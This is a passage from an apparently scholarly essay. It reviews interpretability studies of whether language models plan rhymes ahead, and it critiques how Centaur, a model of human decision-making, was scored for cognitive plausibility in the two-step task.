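To test whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme, they gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and asked it to complete the line. One of Gemma2 9B's couplets ended "And stood for years, enduring every trick", to rhyme with "brick". When steered towards "pain", the model favoured "enduring sun and rain". Many people would guess "rain" after "sun and", even without seeing the first line. In every model, the completed lines had the intended rhyme more often than chance, and almost as often with steering as without it.

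Maar and colleagues also asked the models questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models.

Both groups tested Qwen3 models on rhymes, but they disagreed about whether the wording of the second line leads up to its ending. One likely reason is that Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, while Maar and colleagues removed it. The first line strongly suggests a rhyme by itself, so when it is present, a slight hint in the second line might make no measurable difference. Removing it makes the test more sensitive to such hints.

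The preparation may also start late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the effect of steering mostly to two attention heads. Copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an ordinary one reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four examples. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually made a difference only near the end of the second line. This resembles what Hanna and Ameisen saw in phrases like "in the night". Preparing the last three or four words counts as planning by their definition, but it is less planning than Claude seemed to do in the rabbit example.

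### Information at the newline that models don't use

Another problem with steering at the last word of the first line is that it can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan ahead. If the vector makes the model represent "brick" as a word that rhymes with "pain", the rhyme will change even in a model that uses this information only when it writes the second line's last word. Success at the newline is harder to explain this way, because the newline has no sound and the model can still use the original rhyme word. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a clear effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

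Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan*, examined the newline in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens later on average. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the newline than at the next token. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

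They then replaced the activations at one position with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the model produced the rhyme from the other prompt when they did this at every layer:

| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
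| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3 27B was the only model that relied on the newline to choose a rhyme. Changing the last word in its early layers changed the rhyme, but this became much less effective around layer 30, just as changing the newline began to work. The other models also had information about the rhyme at the newline, but they evidently took the rhyme from the last word.

Five attention heads seem to move the information about the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3 27B. When Ma and Rui replaced these heads' outputs with the ones they would have produced if only the rhyme word had changed, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time. Replacing everything at the newline in a single layer produced it 63% of the time in the best layer. These estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

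This experiment tests only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because Ma and Rui didn't measure whether the words in the middle of the line led up to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues did measure this, and for Gemma3 27B they got similar results whether they steered at the newline or at the last word. Gemma3 27B is therefore one of the open models with the best evidence for the kind of planning that Anthropic described.

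### Attempts to reproduce the result in small models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a specific later word and if suppressing it removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met these criteria. The features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last step, so the model appeared to be improvising.

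The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues could classify 24 of 60 programming tasks. The model planned in 13 of these and improvised in 11. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires a comma after the name of the list, then an instruction containing "1". A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

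This feature first appeared at the word "sorted", in the network's first layer. The network can have done little computation by then, so the feature may reflect how often "1" follows "sorted" in code. Such a simple association can satisfy a causal definition of planning.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis*, Jacopin (April 2026) tried to independently verify Anthropic's result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one four-line poem, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and added one for "around", at one position at a time. The probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 for changes at almost every position, but 0.457 for a change at the last one. Llama's results followed the same pattern.

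But the last position was the token just before the rhyme, not the newline at the end of the previous line. An improvising model also has to choose its rhyme there, so the result doesn't distinguish improvising from planning. In a correction added in July 2026, Jacopin reported that the newline had no effect on the rhyme in these models.

The newer study, from September, gave small models a better chance to plan by having them write the whole last line. Jacopin steered them at the newline and collected 8,640 lines in all. The intervention was strong but brief. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the word added by steering became the first word 703 times, as in "Around the beach he soon found out," which still ended with the old rhyme.

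That could have happened because the transcoder lacked the right features, so Jacopin also replaced all of Gemma's activations at the newline with those from a poem that needed another rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines ended with the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the change, which was not a significant difference. Jacopin describes the original finding as "not recovered" in small models rather than refuted.

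### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what they accept as planning:

| Study | Models | Evidence looked for | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound features change the rhyme and the line prepares for it | Larger models change the rhyme, but rarely prepare for it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering changes the rhyme and the line makes it easier to guess | Found in all models |
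| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Activations at the newline determine the rhyme | Found only in Gemma-3 27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature for the exact word changes the ending and the words before it | Not found |
| Jacopin, September | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Changes at the newline alter the rhyme | Not found |

Some of these results are compatible. If a model prepares for a sound such as "-ain" without choosing a word, Maar and colleagues would count that as planning, but Nainani and colleagues would not. A model that keeps attending to the rhyme word could also prepare the end of its line without using the newline.

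Steering strength probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Jacopin found that the best strength varied from 1 to 25 between combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In one case, adding one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while adding a different one raised it almost 34,000-fold. Even then the probability stayed below 1%, so such ratios can make a negligible effect look large.

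Jacopin also repeated Maar and colleagues' procedure on three models and found that the steering vector's length ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying the vector by 1.5 therefore doesn't produce equally strong interventions across models, although part of the difference may only reflect the usual size of each model's activations.

Larger models generally rhyme and plan better, but size alone doesn't explain the differing results. Steering at the newline works in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 70B. Something about how the Gemma models were built or trained may matter, but nobody has identified what.

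### A target word is not a transition model

These studies are relevant to one part of the critique of Centaur. A single forward pass can represent a later word and use it to choose the next token, as the choice of "an" shows. But the model will write that later word itself, whereas in the two-step task a player picks a spaceship and the environment determines where it lands.

If writing a token counts as an action, the transition model for text is trivial. The new state is always the old text with that token added:

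T(s,a,s') = 1 if s' is s followed by a, and 0 otherwise

The model doesn't have to learn this from experience, and there are no rare transitions. It may be uncertain about what it will write later, but that is uncertainty about its own choices.

An estimate of how likely a partial line is to lead to the planned word would be closer to a transition model. For example, "His hunger was like a starving" makes "rabbit" much more likely than "His hunger was a powerful" does. A model could compare possible phrases and pick the one most likely to lead to the planned word, but none of the experiments shows that models do this. A learned association between animals and comparisons would also produce "like a starving", just as Wang's recurrent network may have had a ready-made response for each good state.

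The interventions in these studies change the target but not the links between words. Replacing "rabbit" with "habit" is therefore more like a reward revaluation than a transition revaluation. Testing for a transition model requires keeping the target and changing the links, such as which ship usually goes to which planet.

A similar test could use an invented language, introduced in the prompt, with one article for animals and another for tools. The prompt would later swap the two articles, so a model that still planned to write "rabbit" would have to change the article before it. Doing so would show that the model can combine a planned word with a rule it has just learned, which neither the rhymes nor the accountant example required. The rule would still be grammatical, so the model wouldn't have to estimate probabilities or predict outcomes outside its control.

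## Whether emergent behaviour implements a cognitive constraint

Even a successful intervention on Centaur's internal pairing of ships and planets might not settle the dispute with Da Pelo and colleagues, because their argument also depends on what a network must contain to count as implementing part of a theory of human choice.

Da Pelo and colleagues distinguish functional models, which only reproduce what a mind does, from structural models, which also share its relevant mechanisms. An aeroplane flies differently from a bird, so it explains little about how birds fly. They class Centaur as a functional model, along with AlphaGo and GPT-5.

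The term "ascription fallacy" refers to inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. When a person switches after a rewarded rare transition, psychologists might explain the switch by planning. When Centaur makes the same switch, the switch alone doesn't justify the same explanation.

The warning seems right, but the two categories leave out an important case. Da Pelo and colleagues trace functionalism to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1960 defined mental states by their relations to inputs, outputs and one another. They argue that Centaur's developers assume a cruder version, in which only outputs matter. Putnam's version also requires the right internal organisation. If some state inside Centaur tracked which planet each ship usually goes to, and combined with the planets' values to determine the choice, it would play the role of a transition model. Centaur would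 then be doing more than matching human outputs, even without a separate table of probabilities.

Da Pelo and colleagues accept that functional and structural models lie on a continuum. A model that shared every property of a person would be another person, so researchers must decide which properties matter. But the paper's scoring method allows only a yes or no for each property.

### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

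The method is the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 2021. It begins with a list of constraints, the mechanisms that a cognitive theory says a system needs for a task. A constraint scores 1 if the system has the mechanism and 0 if it only reproduces the effect. Da Pelo and colleagues scored Centaur on four constraints for the two-step task:

| Constraint | Weight | Score | Their reason |
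|---|---|---|---|
| Learning step by step from feedback | 1/3 | 0 | The weights don't change during the task |
| Model-based evaluation | 1/3 | 0 | The behaviour "emerges from the forward pass", with no explicit T |
| Keeping information until the outcome | 1/6 | 1 | Attention can retrieve earlier parts of the session |
| Limited memory | 1/6 | 0 | People hold three or four items, while Centaur has no such limit |

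The structural score S is the weighted sum of these scores, and the functional score is whatever remains:

S = Σ w(i) s(i) = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

F = 1 − S ≈ 0.83

The functional-to-structural ratio is then

F / (S + 0.01) ≈ 4.72

The 0.01 is there to prevent division by zero. A ratio above 1 marks a system as mainly functional. To combine the ratio with their other measures, Da Pelo and colleagues convert it into an index between 0 and 1, which equals 1/(1 + ratio), or 0.17 for Centaur. The overall plausibility score is

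0.5 × index + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance match ≈ 0.42

Centaur's generality score is 0.37. It gets full marks for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, but none for vision or for sensing and movement. Sensing and movement make up half of the score. Centaur's performance match score is 0.96, the average of 0.93 for accuracy and 1 for reproducing human errors.

The accuracy score is a poor measure of how well a system predicts people. It equals 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the system's NLL and 0.58, the NLL of a hybrid cognitive model. The score therefore falls whether a system predicts better or worse than the cognitive model. By this formula, guessing would score 0.90. Llama without fine-tuning, with an NLL of 0.63, would score 0.95, higher than Centaur.

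Da Pelo and colleagues' error score also relies on the debatable assumption that model-free choices are errors. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, model-free learners won as often as planners in the original task. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur full marks because its runs show the same spread from model-free to model-based as people's do.

### Changing one judgement

The plausibility score depends heavily on the 0 for model-based evaluation. The first column of figures below comes from Da Pelo and colleagues. The other two are new calculations that use their formulas and change only how the model-based evaluation constraint counts.

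| Measure | Scored 0 | Left out as untested | Scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural score | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Functional-to-structural ratio | 4.72 | 2.88 | 0.98 |
| Overall plausibility | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

If Centaur scored 1, it would lie almost exactly on the boundary between functional and structural models. Its ratio would be below 1 only because of the added 0.01.

The size of the change follows from the formulas. Replacing F with 1 − S turns the index into (S + 0.01)/1.01, which is nearly equal to S. A constraint with a weight of one third therefore adds about 0.33 to the index and half of that to overall plausibility.

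Da Pelo and colleagues tested only how sensitive their result was to the weights. They raised and lowered each weight by 30%, and plausibility stayed between 0.32 and 0.51. A constraint that scores 0 contributes nothing however large its weight, so varying the weights could not test how much the result depends on the yes-or-no judgements. The recalculated value of 0.59 is above the 0.32 to 0.51 range.

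The middle column treats the mechanism as unknown and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Da Pelo and colleagues similarly leave response times out of the performance match because they had no suitable measure. The grid can't settle whether Centaur uses a transition model, because that question has to be answered before the score can be calculated. None of this shows that Centaur deserves a 1.

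### Why matching choices is not enough

Da Pelo and colleagues have good reasons not to award a 1 based on behaviour. Many mechanisms can produce the same choices, as the latent-state learner shows. Centaur was also trained directly to agree with people, so we would expect it to agree with them whether or not its mechanisms are similar to theirs.

*Not Even Wrong* also argues that a theory of cognition should rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. But Centaur would probably learn to predict these patterns if someone trained it on invented data that contained them. Even if Centaur had predicted people badly, that would not have refuted any particular idea about the mind, because the fault might have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method or the transformer architecture.

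This is a strong objection to calling Centaur a theory, but it bears much less on what happens inside the network. Centaur's developers didn't propose a mechanism for the two-step task, but training may have produced one anyway, and finding it would take an experiment.

Predictive models can also help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues see "tremendous potential for guiding the development of cognitive theories" in Centaur. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) defends this use, in which researchers revise a simple, readable model until it predicts people about as well as Centaur does. In one case, people chose between two products based on expert ratings. An early model, which used the best expert's rating only to break ties, had an AIC of 181.7. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted and this model missed, then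 replaced the strict rule with a weighted average. The AIC fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. The revised model provides the explanation, but the example doesn't show that Centaur itself makes choices this way.

### Absent or only untested

Da Pelo and colleagues inferred that Centaur has no transition model because a transformer has no dedicated component for storing T. They did not look for one in Centaur's activations. The Sokoban network had no dedicated component for the effects of a push either, but researchers found those effects in its weights.

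They are also more lenient about memory. They give Centaur a 1 for keeping information because attention gives it access to earlier parts of the session, although they acknowledge that this differs considerably from human working memory. So for this constraint, they accept an unfamiliar mechanism spread over many attention heads.

They could reply that the two cases differ because every transformer has access to earlier text by design, whereas nothing in the design guarantees that a network will combine transitions with values. They could add that anyone who claims that Centaur plans has to provide the evidence. Both points seem fair, but they only support recording the mechanism as unproven, since recording it as absent would require a negative result from a test that could have detected it.

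### What it takes to carry out an equation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a definition that would make such a test possible. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if its states translate into the algorithm's states in a way that preserves cause and effect:

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. For every change i to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Making change i, running the network and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as making change ω(i) and running the algorithm.

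The definition doesn't require a separate component for each quantity. One of their examples is an algorithm that checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. In a small network that does this, one unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Neither unit stores the answer, but the inputs are equal exactly when the two units have the same value.

The same approach would work for the two-step task. The algorithm has one variable for which ship usually goes where and others for the values of the planets. Suppose again that ship A usually goes to red, that B usually goes to blue, and that red is worth 0.8 and blue 0.3. If Centaur carries out the model-based equation, changes to the matching parts of its activations should shift its preference like this:

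| What the researchers swap | Q(A) − Q(B) | Preferred ship |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.20 | A |
| The pairing of ships and planets | −0.20 | B |
| The values of the planets | −0.20 | B |
| Both | +0.20 | A |

The last row, which combines both changes, is the most informative. A network that combines the pairing with the values should return to A. If each change merely pushed the network towards B, making both would push it further towards B.

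*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a good objection to this approach. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. It also reports perfect translations for language models with random weights, on a task that requires identifying the recipient in a sentence. Without some limit on the translation, the claim that a distributed computation in Centaur carries out the model-based equation would be trivially true.

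The problem doesn't arise if the translation has to be linear, as most researchers assume in practice. But Sutter and colleagues point out that networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, and they see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow. They also found that simpler translations were enough for language models later in training, so a translation's complexity may be evidence of what a network has learned.

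Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best explored through generalisation and prediction. For Centaur, this could mean finding a simple translation on some sessions and then testing it, unchanged, on sessions with new ships and a different story. A complicated translation that did all the computation itself would be less likely to pass.

### The level at which the constraint applies

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level describes the system's goal, the algorithmic level describes the steps it takes, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend using these levels to study language models.

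*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, points out that different algorithms can achieve the same goal. Different physical systems can also run the same algorithm. *Not Even Wrong* accepts a version of this when it says the mapping between physical and informational explanations isn't unique, and gives the example of genes as codes and the DNA that carries them.

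The dispute over Centaur looks different depending on the level of the model-based constraint:

- As a goal, it requires only choices that reflect where each ship usually leads and how good each planet is. Some of Centaur's runs seem to meet this.
- As an algorithm, it requires representing the transitions and the values and combining them, in whatever form. Nobody has tested whether Centaur does this.
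- As a physical implementation, it might require something like the brain's own circuits. Centaur would fail, but so would every conventional computer model of planning.

Da Pelo and colleagues state the constraint as an equation that a system has to compute, so they seem to mean the algorithmic level. But they justify the 0 by saying that the behaviour comes out of a single forward pass, which describes how the network runs rather than the steps it carries out.

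Marr's levels can also be used against Centaur's defenders. If many algorithms can achieve the same goal, human-like choices show only that Centaur and people behave alike at the computational level. *Not Even Wrong* extends this point to the brain scans, and argues that Centaur matches them because of the structure of the task, not because it shares an algorithm with people.

A further objection to the strict rule is that nobody has found an explicit representation of T in a human brain either. Daw and colleagues inferred planning mainly from when people repeated or switched their choices, and the standard hybrid model is a description fitted to choices. If this pattern of choices counts as evidence of planning in people, one could ask why it doesn't in Centaur.

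Critics can answer that the evidence about people is broader. Da Pelo and colleagues cite work in which people relied less on planning when a second task overloaded their working memory. In mice, researchers have recorded predictions of the next state and disrupted the brain region that carries them. People also don't learn the task by studying millions of other people's choices, so there is less reason to suspect them of imitating a planner. This justifies more confidence about people than about Centaur. But that is a difference in the strength of the evidence, not in what counts as model-based, and a mechanism that qualifies in a person should also qualify in a network.

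### When good performance proves a transition model

The spaceships can illustrate how Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to fly ship A ten times and must first bet on whether more than r of the flights will land on red. Researchers repeat the bet with different values of r.

If the true chance of landing on red is 0.7, the chance of at most six landings is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An agent that always picks the more likely outcome will therefore bet on "more than six" when r is 6, and on "at most seven" when r is 7. Researchers can infer from this switch that the true chance is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The range narrows with more flights.

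The theorem makes several assumptions, and the two-step task meets few of them:

| What the theorem assumes | The two-step task |
|---|---|
| The agent pursues whichever of many goals it receives | The only goal is to collect treasure |
| Its success rate is close enough to the best possible on those goals | Choosing ships at random costs almost nothing in the original task |
| The transition probabilities never change | The ships' odds are fixed, but the aliens' odds drift |
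| The agent can observe the complete state | The aliens' current odds are hidden |
| The agent has no randomness in its choices | People and Centaur both choose with some randomness |

The environment must also have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions in the table. For agents that choose randomly, the estimates become less accurate, and the proof requires a success rate of more than half the best possible. The paper also reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to pursue, but the agent must still handle long sequences of sub-goals, which the two-step task does not require.

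The guarantee is very weak when the sequences are short. For a transition with a true probability of 0.7 and an agent that always acts optimally, goals with only two sub-goals give a maximum error of about 0.65, so an estimate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.

The theorem's assumptions may be stricter than necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transitions with a low average error.

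Researchers could put similar bets to Centaur at the end of a session. Centaur learned to predict human answers, so the results would partly reflect its predictions of how people would bet. Even a clear result would not refute Da Pelo and colleagues. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Using a transition model as people do

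Model-based evaluation is one of the grid's four constraints on the two-step task. The other three concern how a system learns and remembers, and a system can use a transition model without learning or remembering as humans do. For example, a planning program with a table of probabilities and unlimited memory is model-based but has none of the human limits, while a model-free learner that can remember only three things has a human-like limit but no transition model. Adding the constraints together hides the difference between these two systems.

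Fixed weights alone don't seem to justify the 0 on trial-by-trial learning. The hybrid cognitive model's five fitted parameters, such as the learning rate, also stay fixed during a session, and only the value estimates change. Wang and colleagues showed that a recurrent network with frozen weights can also keep such estimates in its activations.

There is a better reason to doubt that Centaur learns as people do. Someone who learns step by step keeps a running estimate and can forget the individual trials. With a learning rate α, the estimate after trial t is

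Q(t) = αr(t) + α(1 − α)r(t−1) + α(1 − α)²r(t−2) + …

plus a shrinking share of the starting value, where r(t) is the reward on trial t. If α is 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. A transformer could get the same result by going back over the whole record at every choice and giving older rewards less weight. Its choices would be identical, but it would not have to carry an estimate from one trial to the next.

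Removing the early trials from the prompt would make Centaur lose whatever it had learned from them, whereas a person who forgot those trials would still have the estimate based on them.

Centaur differs from people more clearly in memory. According to O'Grady (2025), critics found that it could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. These findings come from other tasks, but they support the 0 for limited memory. They don't show whether Centaur uses transitions, since a model could plan with them whether or not its memory is limited.

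Response times are harder to compare. Binz and colleagues predicted them using Hick's law, under which people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance in human response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this uncertainty is calculated from the choice probabilities that Centaur learned to match, so it adds no independent evidence about timing. The time a forward pass takes depends on the hardware and prompt length, not on how difficult a person would find the choice.

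Da Pelo and colleagues' broader conclusion, that Centaur is not a plausible model of how people make these decisions, could therefore hold even if Centaur has a transition model, because it would still lack human limits on memory and probably human learning. But these differences are not evidence that Centaur lacks a transition model.

Testing whether Centaur's planning is human-like would require other experiments, such as inserting a demanding second task between the choices in a transcript and having Centaur do both tasks. In people, a second task like this weakens model-based choice. If Centaur's choices remained just as model-based, it would probably be doing something different from people, even if it was using a transition model.
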